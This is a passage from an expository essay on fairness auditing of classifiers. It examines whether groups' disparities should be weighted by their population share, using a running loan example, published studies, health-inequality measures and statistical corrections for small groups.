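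In an appendix, Himmelreich and colleagues report an experiment that varies the data in both ways described above. They trained boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, on four public datasets: adult (incomes), bank (a marketing campaign), meps20 (medical spending) and titanic (shipwreck survival). They looked at groups that make up at most 10 percent of the data. In one version they subsampled only the small group, which changes its share. In the other they subsampled the whole dataset, which leaves the share roughly unchanged. With p between 0 and 1, the derivation predicts that more data will raise the weighted disparity in the first version and lower it in the second.

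The experiment is a weak test of the derivation because it measures accuracy on all members of the group, including those in the training data. Suppose a model's accuracy is 95 percent on people it trained on and 80 percent on new people. With a tenth of the group in the training data, its measured accuracy for the group is 81.5 percent. With nine tenths, it is 93.5 percent, even though the model is no better on new people. If the rest of the dataset stays in training throughout, including training data in the measurement makes the small group's gap appear to shrink faster than it does. The estimate of p is then too high, and the experiment underestimates how much a larger share raises the weighted disparity.

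In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by removing some or all of a disadvantaged group's records from the training data while keeping the test data intact. Across seven datasets on subjects such as income, credit, reoffending and medical images, they found that underrepresentation causes less discrimination than researchers usually assume. Wrong labels, which they simulated by changing some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative, could cause far more. Collecting more records with the same faulty labels will reproduce the fault, so this part of the difference belongs to the constant term in the law.

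In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, a follow-up to Rolf and colleagues' work, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) also found that a group's share of the training data often matters little. They fine-tuned models on datasets of constant size, varying a group's share from 0 to 100 percent. They fitted straight lines to the results because power laws like the one above were too unstable. On real data, the slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate for old patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. But a skin lesion model was almost 10 percent less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on that source.

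At a slope of 0.14, raising D's share from 1 to 10 percent would add only about 0.013 to its accuracy. D's weighted disparity would then be about 0.024, nearly nine times its original value. Accuracy may improve more steeply than a straight line predicts when a group goes from almost no records to a few, although Alloula and colleagues also checked the range from 0 to 10 percent separately. Most of their experiments retrain only the model's last layer. When they retrained the whole model, some effects on loss were up to ten times as large.

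Their explanation is that a group's share matters when the model represents that group differently from others. They measure this difference with the total variation distance, the largest gap between two groups in the probability of any single event. Here the events concern the model's internal representation of people with the same true label. If the distance is at most ε, two last layers trained on different mixes can differ in their accuracy for a group by at most 2ε plus the difference in their overall accuracy. In tests on two large radiology models, balancing the data by type of image helped noticeably, while balancing it by gender or race had little effect. The weighted disparity would therefore rise almost in proportion to the group's share for many of the groups that fairness audits cover.

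The choice of records can matter more than their number. Performance on the other studies in Rolf and colleagues' skin lesion data improved slightly when they removed one study that supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images. In *Fairness Without Harm*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2024) choose new records by estimating how each would affect accuracy and fairness on a small validation set. Only the validation set needs to include group membership. On three datasets, including the Adult data, they report that this can reduce the difference between group and overall loss without reducing accuracy. A p estimated from randomly chosen records may therefore understate what a developer can achieve by choosing records carefully.

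### Dataset share and population share

A good reply to the incentive argument is that Kearns and colleagues define a group's share over a fixed population and assume the data are a random sample from it. Recruiting 1,000 more members of D changes the dataset but not the population. D is still 1 percent of the people the classifier will make decisions about, so its weight should still be 0.01.

This distinction is easy to miss in practice. Kearns and colleagues prove that a large random sample gives accurate estimates, then assume for the rest of the paper that "the empirical data defines the distribution of interest". Their training method therefore takes each group's share from the dataset. This is harmless for a random sample, but a developer who ran the same method on a dataset with extra members of D would give D too much weight.

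The remedy is to weight each record by its group's population share divided by its share of the dataset. Rolf and colleagues describe this for training, where it's called importance weighting, and an auditor can do the same. With D at 10 percent of the dataset, each member of D counts as 0.01/0.10 = 0.1 of a person, and everyone else counts as 0.99/0.90 = 1.1. If the classifier hasn't changed, the overall accuracy is

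0.10 × 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 1.1 × 0.879 = 0.876,

which is the original figure. D's weighted disparity also returns to 0.0028. If retraining raises D's accuracy to 0.795, as in the table, the weighted disparity falls to 0.0008, the same as if the developer had recruited 100,000 people at random.

With population weights, the sampling error of D's weighted disparity also falls from 0.0003 to 0.0001 after the developer recruits 1,000 more members of D, instead of rising to 0.0009. Importance weights can make estimates unstable when a group is badly underrepresented, because a few records count for many people. Oversampling D makes the estimate more stable, because each of D's records counts for less than one person.

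A developer can also add the new records to the training data and leave the audit data as they are. The shares in the audit then don't change, and any improvement in D's accuracy lowers its weighted disparity. But the auditor still has only the original members of D with which to measure that disparity.

So the incentive argument is a sound objection to audits that use dataset shares, but not to the definition itself. The reply removes the penalty for collecting data on D but offers little reward for it. At a threshold of 0.01, D passes whatever the classifier does, so a developer who only wants to pass has no reason to spend money on D's records. Under the plain condition with a threshold of 0.05, D's gap of 0.276 would fail, which would give the developer a reason to collect them.

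### When the population shares are unknown

The developer in the example can already estimate the groups' population shares, because the original 10,000 people were a random sample. The estimate of D's share has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. If the developer also recorded who was recruited later, the auditor can weight the records correctly for every group on the list, including groups that overlap with D.

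This fails when nobody knows how the dataset was assembled. Many public datasets combine several sources, and an outside auditor may receive the records without any account of who recruited whom. Official statistics can sometimes fill the gap, but they are more likely to exist for women and for people over 60 than for a combination of five or six attributes. They also may not cover the right people. Singh and colleagues advise auditors to define the target population first, which for a lender would typically be loan applicants in its area. A group's share of applicants may be quite different from its share of residents. If the sample does not match the target population, the findings apply only to the population the sample represents.

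False positive rates are harder still, because the weight is the fraction of people who are in the group and have a negative label. A lender usually sees whether people repay only if it approves them, so it doesn't know how many rejected applicants would have defaulted. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018) shows how to correct for this with a second dataset from the target population, which must record people's features and groups but can omit their true labels. The method reweights the labeled records so that each kind of person is as common as in the second dataset. It works only if, among people with the same recorded features and group, having a label is unrelated to the outcome. According to the paper, this kind of extra information is available only "in rare situations".

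Weighting groups to their correct shares also doesn't fix biased selection within a group. If the developer finds the 1,000 new members of D through one clinic or one employer, weighting them by 0.1 restores D's share, but the auditor still measures accuracy only for that clinic's patients or that employer's staff. The target population may also be a choice. Ceross and Zhu held a set of census records and model predictions fixed, varied only the population weights, and found that the reported change in disparity depended on which population the weights represented.

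## Does the weight give small groups a weaker standard?

Even if the auditor knows every share and every rate exactly, D passes at a threshold of 0.01 whatever the classifier does. Two groups of researchers see a moral fault here. Their argument has three premises:

1. A fairness standard should not be lower for disadvantaged groups.
2. The weighted condition sets a lower standard for small groups than for large ones.
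3. Small groups include disadvantaged ones.

### The premises

Himmelreich and colleagues call the principle in the first premise minimal justice and describe it as a weak form of prioritarianism, the view that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. A prioritarian would give D more weight than A, but minimal justice requires only that D get at least as much weight as A. A single limit on every group's gap therefore satisfies it.

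Foulds and colleagues derive a similar requirement from intersectionality, a body of thought about how racism, sexism and other forms of oppression combine. One of their five criteria is that a fairness definition should protect minority groups, which often suffer most from discrimination. They judge that the weighted condition for approval rates can meet the other four criteria but not this one.

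These demands are modest compared with some principles in political philosophy. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) presents several of those principles as tests for group fairness. Under maximin, a developer picks the decision rule that gives the worst-off group the highest expected benefit. Under sufficientarianism, every group's expected benefit must reach a fixed level. Neither test weights groups by size, so D would count fully under both.

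The second premise follows from arithmetic. If one group is 1/c the size of another, the weighted condition allows it a gap c times as large. Group C has nine times as many members as D, so at a threshold of 0.01, C may have a gap of up to 0.11 and D up to 1. If the other groups' accuracies stay fixed, C passes until its accuracy drops below about 0.76, while D passes at any accuracy. D's actual gap is 3.6 times C's, but its weighted disparity is only 40 percent of C's.

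The third premise is empirical. Himmelreich and colleagues give the examples of Hungarian Roma, who face discrimination in housing, and French people of Maghrebi origin, who face it in the labor market. Foulds and colleagues cite a survey of 6,450 transgender and gender non-conforming people. In that survey, people of color, a minority within this minority, experienced the most serious discrimination, especially Black respondents.

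But size and disadvantage don't always go together. Women are about half of most populations, and the weighted condition is strictest for groups of that size. At a threshold of 0.01, women's rate can differ from men's by at most 0.04. A small privileged group gets as much leeway as a small disadvantaged one. Whether the condition violates minimal justice therefore depends on which groups are small, and Himmelreich and colleagues say only that it "may" do so.

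The argument also assumes that a tighter limit on the gap helps the group. This is plausible for accuracy when a group does worse than average, but less so for rates of positive predictions. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) examines a method that weights training records to make group membership independent of the outcome, which moves each group's predictions toward the overall rate. The overall rate is closer to the rates of larger groups, so the predictions for smaller groups move further. For a group in which the outcome was more common, the method reduced the predicted odds by about 23 percent when the group was a minority, about 16 percent when the groups were equal in size, and 7 percent when it was the majority. The rate of missed positives also rose most when the group was a minority and least when it was the majority. If the outcome were an illness, a looser limit could mean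 fewer missed diagnoses in a small group.

### Small groups in census and court data

Foulds and colleagues found that weighted disparities rose with group size in the Adult data, which are census records from 1994. Their plot covers groups defined by race, gender, nationality and combinations of these. Because the measure's verdict depends on the largest weighted disparity, they concluded that a small minority will most likely have no direct effect on it. Some of the increase with group size comes from the weighting itself, since groups with equal gaps would have weighted disparities proportional to their shares of the population. But the plot also shows that small groups' gaps were not large enough to make up for their low weights.

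Another result from the same data supports this. The largest weighted disparity was 0.0434 when Foulds and colleagues divided people by gender alone, and 0.0455 when they also divided them by race and nationality. But the largest ratio between two groups' rates of the same outcome, which is the basis of their own measure, rose from about 2.8 to 7.2. The weighted disparity hardly reflected the much larger differences between the smaller groups.

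They also trained three classifiers on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, with groups defined by race and gender. One had no fairness penalty, one had a penalty on the largest weighted disparity, and one had a penalty on the largest ratio.

| Penalty in training | Largest weighted disparity | Largest ratio between groups | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.062 | 2.5 | 0.700 |
| On weighted disparity | 0.017 | 2.3 | 0.690 |
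| On ratio | 0.015 | 1.2 | 0.686 |

Both penalties cut the largest weighted disparity by about three quarters, but only the penalty on the ratio lowered the ratio by much. Foulds and colleagues report that the penalty on weighted disparity did not improve results for small groups, while the penalty on the ratio improved them for groups of all sizes. The contrast is weaker when the rates are calculated from the model's predicted probabilities instead of its final decisions. The penalty on weighted disparity then lowered the largest ratio from 2.2 to 1.5, and the penalty on the ratio lowered it to 1.2.

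Foulds and colleagues also used the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, to see how evenly each fairness measure's values are spread across the population. The coefficient ranged from 0.26 to 0.38 for weighted disparities and from 0.10 to 0.15 for their own measure. These results add little to the plot, because unequal group sizes would produce a high coefficient for weighted disparities even if every group had the same gap.

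### The share as a stand-in for uncertainty

Defenders of the weight can reply that it is a concession to limited data, not a moral ranking of groups. Kearns and colleagues give limited data as their reason for using it, and Foulds and colleagues accept that dropping it has a drawback. The auditor loses a guarantee that depends only on the total sample size, and then needs a reasonable number of people from each group.

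Foulds and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different aims. Kearns and colleagues want to protect every group that someone might deliberately target, and there may be too many of these to check one by one. Foulds and colleagues consider two or three attributes, which often give only 4 to 32 groups, and they say that auditors can often get enough data for each.

Uncertainty also depends on how many members a group has in the sample, not on its share. Ferrara and colleagues calculate how many members a group needs before an auditor can find, with statistical significance, that it is disadvantaged. If a classifier rejects 30 percent of people overall, 6 rejections in a group of 10 are enough. If it rejects 90 percent, the group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected. In the loan example, the classifier rejects 60 of D's 100 members and 28 percent of people overall, so the evidence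 about D is more than enough, even though D's weight is only 0.01.

When there is too little evidence, the correct conclusion is that we don't know whether the classifier treats the group fairly. The weighted condition doesn't allow for that conclusion, so the classifier passes.

A related defense is that very small groups can make an unweighted standard impossible to meet. *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* uses the weight because, without it, the sizes of the smallest groups limit how far any program can reduce the largest gap. This is a good reason to excuse a group of one, but D has 100 members, so its rate could match any overall rate to within half a percentage point.

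Defenders can also point out that a low enough threshold still protects small groups. To limit D's gap to 0.05, the auditor would need a threshold of 0.0005. That threshold would be hard to use with 10,000 people because the sampling error of A's weighted disparity is 0.0016, so A would fail about three times in four even if its true gap were zero. Reducing the margin of error in the general guarantee from 0.01 to 0.0005 would take about 400 times as much data, so the auditor would lose much of the weight's statistical benefit.

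### The share as a count of people affected

A different defense disputes the second premise. In a population of 10,000, a threshold of 0.01 allows every group up to 100 decisions more or fewer than the average rate would give. Counted this way, the standard is the same for every group, and D passes because its 100 members can't suffer 100 extra errors. The disagreement is then about whether a fairness standard should equalize each member's risk of an error or the number of extra errors in each group.

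The number of errors matters for some purposes. A developer who can fix the classifier for only one group would prevent about 68 errors by bringing C up to the average, but only 28 by doing the same for D. Foulds and colleagues acknowledge a similar defense from total utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare. On that view, a gain for a large group can justify a loss for a smaller one. They object that total utilitarianism also permits outcomes in which many people are badly off. But they say they aren't denying that the weighted condition is a valid notion of fairness, only showing that it doesn't fully capture the principles of intersectional feminism. Islam, Keya and colleagues (2023) repeat this position in *Differential Fairness* and broadly agree with a critic who says that equal rates may not go far enough to correct structural oppression.

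A utilitarian also has reason to be wary of the weighted condition. In the running example, only A fails, because it does better than average, so the developer could pass by making the classifier worse for A. If A's accuracy fell from 0.90 to about 0.88, all four groups would pass, but the classifier would make 110 more errors and nobody would be better off. A utilitarian who wants fewer errors would reject that change. The utilitarian argument therefore supports using the number of extra errors to decide which problem to fix first, but not using the weighted condition as a pass-or-fail test.

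A small share can also be a large number of people. In a country of 300 million, a group with a 1 percent share has 3 million members. If their accuracy were 0.60 and overall accuracy 0.876, they would suffer about 828,000 extra errors. Their weighted disparity would be 0.0028, the same as for D's 28 extra errors in a population of 10,000. An auditor who cares about how many people a classifier harms should set a limit on that number, which would not depend on the size of the rest of the population.

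A group's share of the data may also be lower than its share of the population. Himmelreich and colleagues note that disadvantaged groups tend to be underrepresented, so a group can look small in a dataset but be large in the population. Suppose D were 4 percent of the population but 1 percent of the records. Its weighted disparity would be 0.0028 using the dataset share, which would pass, but 0.0107 using the population share, which is just over the threshold.

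*Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* compared regularly updated classifiers with unchanged ones on census employment data from 29 states, and the choice of weights reversed the result. When every record counted equally, updating narrowed the gap in false positive rates between Black and white people by an average of 0.69 percentage points. When each record counted for the number of people it represented, updating widened the gap by 0.53 points. The false positive rate for Black people rose in both cases, by 0.56 points with equal weights and 1.06 points with population weights, so the narrower gap did not mean that they were better off.

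The weighted condition can also miss harm to many people when that harm is spread over many groups. Suppose 10,000 people belong to 100 groups of equal size, and the classifier's accuracy is 1 for half of the groups and 0.60 for the others. Overall accuracy is 0.80, so every group has a gap of 0.20 and a weighted disparity of 0.002. All 100 groups pass at a threshold of 0.01, although 5,000 people each face a 40 percent chance of a wrong decision. Adding larger groups would reveal this harm only if one of them contained many more badly served groups than well-served ones.

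The choice of what to measure can also depend on whether an auditor weights preferences by how many people hold them. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) asked people which measures mattered to them in a job-matching system and sorted them into clusters by their answers. The two largest clusters, with 89 percent of participants, cared only about performance, while three small clusters were generally concerned with fairness. According to the study, averaging everyone's preferences could marginalize minorities. But the people in the small clusters hold minority opinions and don't necessarily belong to the groups that a classifier treats badly.

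### The share as moral importance

The weight could also reflect the view that a group matters in proportion to its size. Kearns and colleagues don't argue for this, but researchers in public health have debated it. In *Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities*, Harper, King and colleagues (2010) argue that statistics alone can't settle whether to weight groups by population, and set out the case for each side.

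Critics of weighting argue that if a society prioritizes equality between racial groups, it is hard to see why the size of each group should matter. Supporters want each individual to count equally. Without weights, each of the roughly 20,000 residents of Lamoille County, Vermont, counts 500 times as much as each of the 10 million residents of Los Angeles County. Harper and colleagues compare the choice to the US Congress, where the Senate gives states equal weight and the House of Representatives gives individuals equal weight.

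The choice between a weighted and an unweighted measure can reverse a finding. Between 1969–1973 and 1999–2003, inequality in life expectancy between American counties rose by 21.2 percent on an unweighted measure and fell by 10.4 percent on a weighted one. The weights may not explain the whole reversal, because the unweighted measure compares each county with the county that has the longest life expectancy, while the weighted one compares it with the national average.

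In other data, the choice of whether to weight groups by size makes little difference. *Time trends in ethnic inequalities in child health and nutrition*, a study of 59 low- and middle-income countries, used several summary measures, some of which weighted ethnic groups by population. The trends were very similar across all the measures.

Counting individuals equally is a good reason to use population weights when adding up inequality across counties, because each county's contribution then reflects how many people live there. But the weighted fairness condition tests each group separately, and passing it guarantees far more to a member of A than to a member of D. An auditor who wants to give each person the same guarantee should limit the plain gap.

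## Combining many groups into one number

An audit of thousands of groups produces thousands of gaps, but a manager choosing between two models usually wants a single figure. The table shows five ways an auditor can combine the groups in the running example into one figure. The last column gives each figure for a classifier that gets every decision about D wrong.

| Summary | Value | Group that contributes most | Value if D's accuracy were 0 |
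|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weighted disparity | 0.0144 | A (the only one that counts) | 0.0180 |
| Sum of weighted disparities | 0.0288 | A (50 percent) | 0.0360 |
| Share-weighted variance of the group rates | 0.0017 (square root 0.041) | D (45 percent) | 0.0086 (square root 0.093) |
| Unweighted mean gap | 0.098 | D (70 percent) | 0.245 |
| Largest plain gap | 0.276 | D (the only one that counts) | 0.870 |

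The first two figures rise by only a quarter when D's accuracy falls from 0.60 to 0. A still has the largest weighted disparity, which rises only because overall accuracy drops slightly further below A's.

The sum of weighted disparities is the average gap across all 10,000 people, counting each person's gap as their group's gap. Here it is 0.0288. When groups do not overlap, half of the sum comes from groups above the average and half from groups below it. A is the only group above the average, so the sum is twice A's weighted disparity. Half the sum, multiplied by 10,000, gives the 144 errors that would have to move from the other groups to A to make all four accuracies equal. The sum can't be interpreted this way when groups overlap. For example, adding "everyone outside D" to the list would raise the sum by 0.0028 without any change in the classifier.

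The share-weighted variance multiplies each group's squared gap by its share and adds up the results. Squaring gives large gaps more influence, which offsets much of D's small weight. Each term equals (√share × gap)², so the variance treats groups much as the size exponent k = 1/2 does.

The unweighted mean gap ignores group size. Mangold and colleagues use a measure of this kind to summarize a whole model in one number.

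### When the largest weighted disparity does not move

Molina and Loiseau, in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, show that the largest weighted disparity can miss a change that affects almost everyone. Their example has 991 groups. One contains 1 percent of the population and each of the other 990 contains 0.1 percent. They compare two classifiers, both of which approve everyone in the largest group:

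- One classifier approves half of the people in each small group.
- The other approves everyone in 495 of the small groups and nobody in the remaining 495.

Both classifiers have an overall approval rate of 0.505, so under each one the largest group has a gap of 0.495 and a weighted disparity of 0.00495. In the small groups, the gap is 0.005 under the even-handed classifier and about 0.5 under the other. The other classifier therefore makes the gap about 100 times as large for 99 percent of people. But a small group's weighted disparity can't exceed its share of 0.001, so the largest weighted disparity remains 0.00495.

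This is a good objection to taking the maximum, but not to weighting by share in general. In the same example, the sum of weighted disparities rises from about 0.01 to 0.50, and the share-weighted variance rises from 0.0025 to 0.25. The sum also reflects the harm in the earlier case of 100 equal groups, where each group's weighted disparity is only 0.002 but the sum is 0.20.

We still learn little about D from the sum. Molina and Loiseau point out that the largest weighted disparity is at most the sum, which is at most the largest plain gap. In the running example, these are 0.0144, 0.0288 and 0.276. An average over people can't come close to the worst group's gap if that group is small.

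### Counting the people who face a large gap

The alternative that Molina and Loiseau propose has two settings, a size of gap ε and a fraction of people δ. A classifier passes if at most a fraction δ of the population faces a gap larger than ε. In the running example, C and D have gaps above 0.05 and together make up 10 percent of the population, so the classifier passes at ε = 0.05 only if δ is at least 0.10. With the 991 groups, the fraction of people who face a gap above 0.05 is 1 percent under the even-handed classifier and 100 percent under the other. (The paper prints 0.99 as the value of δ for both classifiers, but under its own definition the even-handed one needs only 0.01.)

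Molina and Loiseau use that version, which compares each group with the population average, only to explain the idea. Their formal definition instead picks one of the classifier's decisions at random, picks two random people who received it, and compares how often their groups receive that decision, using the absolute logarithm of the ratio between the two rates.

One argument for weighting by group size is that a guarantee for every group may be pointless when there are very many groups. On this view, an algorithm that discriminates against one person in a thousand could be called fair to an extent, and the people affected might be few enough to compensate directly. An auditor who disagrees can lower δ, and as δ approaches zero the standard approaches the unweighted one.

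The figure is easier to explain than a weighted disparity, since readers can understand "10 percent of people belong to a group whose accuracy is more than 5 points from the average" without knowing the formula. But it has weaknesses. At δ = 0.01 the classifier may treat D in any way, which is also true of the weighted condition at a threshold of 0.01. D's gap of 0.276 counts no more per person than C's gap of 0.076. The result also depends heavily on ε. At ε = 0.02 the fraction rises to 70 percent, mostly because A, the best-served group, is 0.024 above average. Reporting the fraction at several values of ε would help, and Molina and Loiseau suggest comparing models on the whole curve.

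Allowing a small fraction δ of exceptions also makes the standard easier to check. Rates for single attributes, such as gender or age band, are far easier to estimate than rates for combinations. Molina and Loiseau prove that if the attributes are independent of one another, both in the whole population and among people who receive the same decision, the largest log ratio for any two combinations is at most the sum of the largest log ratios for each attribute. Real attributes are seldom independent, so Molina and Loiseau add a term that depends on how closely the attributes are related. This term is proportional to 1/√δ, so reducing δ from 10 percent to 1 percent roughly triples it. The resulting limit covers all but a fraction δ of cases, so it guarantees nothing for a group whose population share is smaller than δ.

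### Variance and the worst group

The largest value for any group and the variance seem to be rival summaries, but Khani and co-authors prove that with k = 1/2 each one limits the other. They start with individuals. The loss variance is the average squared difference between one person's loss and the average loss. Let M be the largest value of √share × gap over every possible group. If losses lie between 0 and 1, then

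M ≤ √(loss variance) ≤ M × √(2 − 4 ln M).

The lower limit on the variance follows from splitting the population into G and everyone else. The total variance of the losses is at least the variance between the two parts, which is at least G's population share times the square of G's gap. Taking square roots gives the first inequality for any group G.

The upper limit follows from looking at everyone whose loss exceeds the average by at least u. These people form a group whose gap is at least u, so the square root of the group's share, times u, is at most M. The share is therefore at most M²/u², which means large departures from the average must be rare. Adding up the squares of all the departures under this restriction gives the second inequality and produces its logarithm.

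If each mistake has a loss of 1, M in the running example is 0.308, the value found earlier for the misclassified people. The square root of the loss variance is √(0.124 × 0.876) = 0.330, and the upper limit is 0.799. Neither M nor the loss variance shows who is affected by the mistakes.

Khani and co-authors therefore define a version for sensitive attributes, called coarse loss variance. It averages the losses of all people with the same combination of attributes, then takes the variance of those averages. If the combinations are A, B, C and D, coarse loss variance is the share-weighted variance in the table, and its square root is 0.041. The same two inequalities hold, but M is now the largest value for any group that the attributes can define. The group with the largest value is C and D together, with a share of 0.10, a gap of 0.096 and a value of 0.030. The square root must therefore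 lie between 0.030 and 0.121.

An auditor who knows only the coarse variance can still calculate an upper bound on any group's gap by dividing the square root of the variance by the square root of the group's share. For D this gives 0.041/0.1 = 0.41. The true gap is 0.276, so the bound is loose, but it does rule out gaps above 0.41. Dividing the largest weighted disparity by D's share gives a bound of 1.44, which is uninformative because a gap can't exceed 1.

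M is also an upper bound on how much the average loss rises when a group's share of the population grows from α to its weight, as Khani and co-authors show. With k = 1/2, D's weight is √0.01 = 0.10, which is also its share in the lender's second city. Overall accuracy there was 0.851 instead of 0.876, a fall of 0.025, which is within the limit of 0.030. With k = 1, a group's weight is its current share, so the result covers only an unchanged population.

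Developers can also train models to reduce these variances. Khani and co-authors added each one in turn as a penalty to logistic regression on their four datasets, again separating people by true label. Each penalty halved the variance it targeted. The average loss rose by 2 to 3 percent with the penalty on loss variance and by 1 to 2 percent with the penalty on coarse variance.

On the reoffending data, the coarse penalty reduced the difference in false positive rates between black and white people from 18 percentage points to 2, and the difference in false negative rates from 30 points to 10. Accuracy fell from 66.8 to 66.1 percent. An earlier method designed to reduce these differences did about as well at the same accuracy. Another reduced both differences to 1 point, but its accuracy was 64.5 percent.

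The coarse penalty was less reliable on the German credit data, which have only 1,000 records. It didn't substantially reduce the coarse variance on test data, but the penalty on individual losses did, even though it doesn't use sensitive attributes. Khani and co-authors note that it takes more data for estimates of the coarse variance to get close to the true value.

### The same choice in health statistics

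Public health agencies have long needed single figures for inequality across regions, ethnic groups and levels of education. The World Health Organization (WHO, 2024) released a handbook on monitoring such inequality. WHO's *Annex 11. Overview of summary measures of health inequality* defines a weighted and an unweighted "mean difference from mean":

- Weighted: the sum, over all groups, of share × |group rate − average rate|.
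- Unweighted: the sum, over all groups, of |group rate − average rate|, divided by the number of groups.

The weighted version is the sum of weighted disparities, and the unweighted one is the mean gap. The annex also includes the share-weighted variance, under the name "between-group variance", and its square root. It omits the largest weighted disparity.

WHO's *Chapter 19. Assessing inequality using summary measures of health inequality* warns that a weighted measure would not capture inequality between Indigenous and other people if the Indigenous group were much smaller, but it doesn't call either weighted or unweighted measures right or wrong. *Summary Measures of Health Inequality* (Schlotheuber and Hosseinpoor, 2022) likewise says that the choice depends on the available data and the purpose of the analysis.

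A practical reason for weighting is to capture changes in a group's size over time. In the homelessness example from WHO's *Chapter 22. Interpreting summary measures of health inequality*, an unweighted measure keeps a small homeless population visible but doesn't reflect a doubling of that population. The lender's two cities show the same effect. D's share is ten times as large in the second city, and the sum of weighted disparities roughly doubles, from 0.029 to 0.059. The unweighted mean gap falls slightly, from 0.098 to 0.090, because the average has moved toward D.

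Weighting by population share hides a badly served group only if the group is small, and it can make inequality look larger if badly served groups are large. WHO compares vaccination rates across Ethiopian regions by measuring how far each region falls below the best-performing one, the capital Addis Ababa. In 2000 the three most populous regions together had 89 percent of the population and coverage of 21 percent or lower, compared with 81 percent in the capital. The weighted measure of inequality was therefore higher than the unweighted one, and it stayed higher until 2019, when the two were level.

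The choice of comparator can also determine whether inequality appears to rise or fall. Harper and colleagues imagine four groups with smoking rates of 50, 40, 30 and 10 percent, and suppose the third group's rate rises to 40 percent. Relative inequality rises by 11.1 percent if they measure it from the healthiest group, but falls by 7.1 percent if they measure it from the average. They trace the use of the average to economics, where a government can move income from rich to poor. Neither health nor accuracy can be transferred this way, although all the summaries in the running example use the average.

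For Wisconsin's 2021 health report card, *Discounting Health Grades for Disparity* chose the between-group variance, partly because it is weighted by population. Of the weighted summaries in the running example, it responds most to D, so an agency that wants population weights can use it without ignoring small groups entirely.

### Summary figures that overstate disparities

The summaries so far treat the measured rates as exact. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of combining group rates, including the largest gap, the mean gap, the variance and the difference between the highest and lowest rates. They found that all six overstate the true disparity on average, just as noise inflates a single measured gap.

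For the variance they derive the size of the error. They use an unweighted variance, which treats every group alike, and show that

average measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error of the group rates.

Suppose 5,000 people belong to 100 groups of 50, and a classifier's true accuracy is 0.8 in every group. The squared standard error of each group's measured accuracy is 0.8 × 0.2/50 = 0.0032. The variance in measured accuracy across groups will therefore average 0.0032, so a group will typically differ from the mean by nearly 6 percentage points, even though the classifier is equally accurate for every group.

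The error can also distort comparisons. If an auditor sorts the same people into 15 age groups and then into 40 language groups, the language groups will be smaller and their rates noisier, so the model will tend to look more unequal by language than by age even if the true spread is the same. A developer who believes the figure may then give up accuracy to fix a disparity that doesn't exist. WHO similarly advises against comparing inequality across classifications with different numbers of groups.

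Weighting by share doesn't remove sampling noise from the variance. A group's squared standard error is inversely proportional to its size, so multiplying by the share cancels the size. Each group therefore adds roughly σ²/n however small it is, where σ² is the variance of one person's result and n is the total number of people. With four groups and 10,000 people, noise adds about 0.00005, or 3 percent of the measured 0.0017. If the same people were spread over the 2,592 groups of the European list, with at least one person in each, noise alone would produce a variance of about 0.028, with a square root of 0.17, even if the true accuracy were 0.876 in every group. Noise affects the largest weighted disparity much less, for the same reason that this measure misses real differences between small groups.

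Lum and colleagues propose correcting the measured variance by subtracting the average squared standard error, and reporting zero if the result is negative. Statisticians have used this method since the 1950s, and it is common in studies that combine results from many experiments. In the running example, the correction lowers the unweighted variance from 0.0177 to 0.0171. D's rate accounts for about nine tenths of the amount subtracted.

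An auditor also needs a margin of error for the corrected variance, usually computed with the bootstrap. The bootstrap draws new samples from the data, which adds a second round of chance variation, so the corrected variance is again too high in each new sample. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice as much in each new sample, which they call a double correction. They tested it on 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups, repeating each test 1,000 times. The table shows how often a 95 percent interval contained the true variance.

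| Group sizes | True accuracy | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Same in all groups | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | Same in all groups | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal | From 0.1 to 0.9 | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | From 0.1 to 0.9 | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

They then trained a classifier on the Adult census data and compared its true positive rates across five racial groups and eight age groups. The smallest age group had 0.1 percent of the test records. Without correction, the intervals for both attributes lay above zero, which would suggest a definite disparity. With the double correction, both intervals included zero, so the data are compatible with equal rates, but also with some real inequality that the small groups have too few records to reveal.

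Correcting the variance adjusts the total but doesn't identify which groups' gaps are probably real. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* adjusts each group separately and takes the unweighted mean of the results. A group contributes nothing if the confidence interval for its disparity includes zero; otherwise it contributes the amount by which its disparity exceeds the margin of error. D's accuracy has a standard error of 0.049, so the margin of a 95 percent interval is about 0.096, and D's contribution drops from 0.276 to about 0.18. Subtracting each group's margin in the same way lowers the mean gap from 0.098 to about 0.06. D still contributes more than any other group, because the amount subtracted depends on how uncertain its rate is, and 100 people are enough to show that its gap is large.

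## Other ways to deal with small groups

Subtracting a margin of error discounts D because only 100 of its members are in the sample, while weighting by share discounts it because it makes up 1 percent of the population. Designers of other fairness rules also have to decide whether to count size, and which kind, and their rules give different results on the running example.

### Size cut-offs in research

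An auditor can set a minimum size, apply the plain condition to every group that reaches it, and ignore the rest. With a minimum size of 2 percent and a threshold of 0.05, A and B pass, C fails with its gap of 0.076, and D is not audited. This protects C better than the weighted condition, which C passes, but neither rule protects D.

Kim and colleagues use a cut-off in a training method for data with many sensitive attributes. They prove a limit on the error in measured unfairness. The limit depends mainly on the smallest group (or complement of a group) on the list, and is roughly proportional to one over the square root of its size. In the running example, the smallest group is D, with 100 members. Dropping D leaves C, with 900, as the smallest, and reduces the limit to about a third. But this limit is one margin for the whole list, and an auditor who gave each group its own margin could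 keep D without widening the margin for A.

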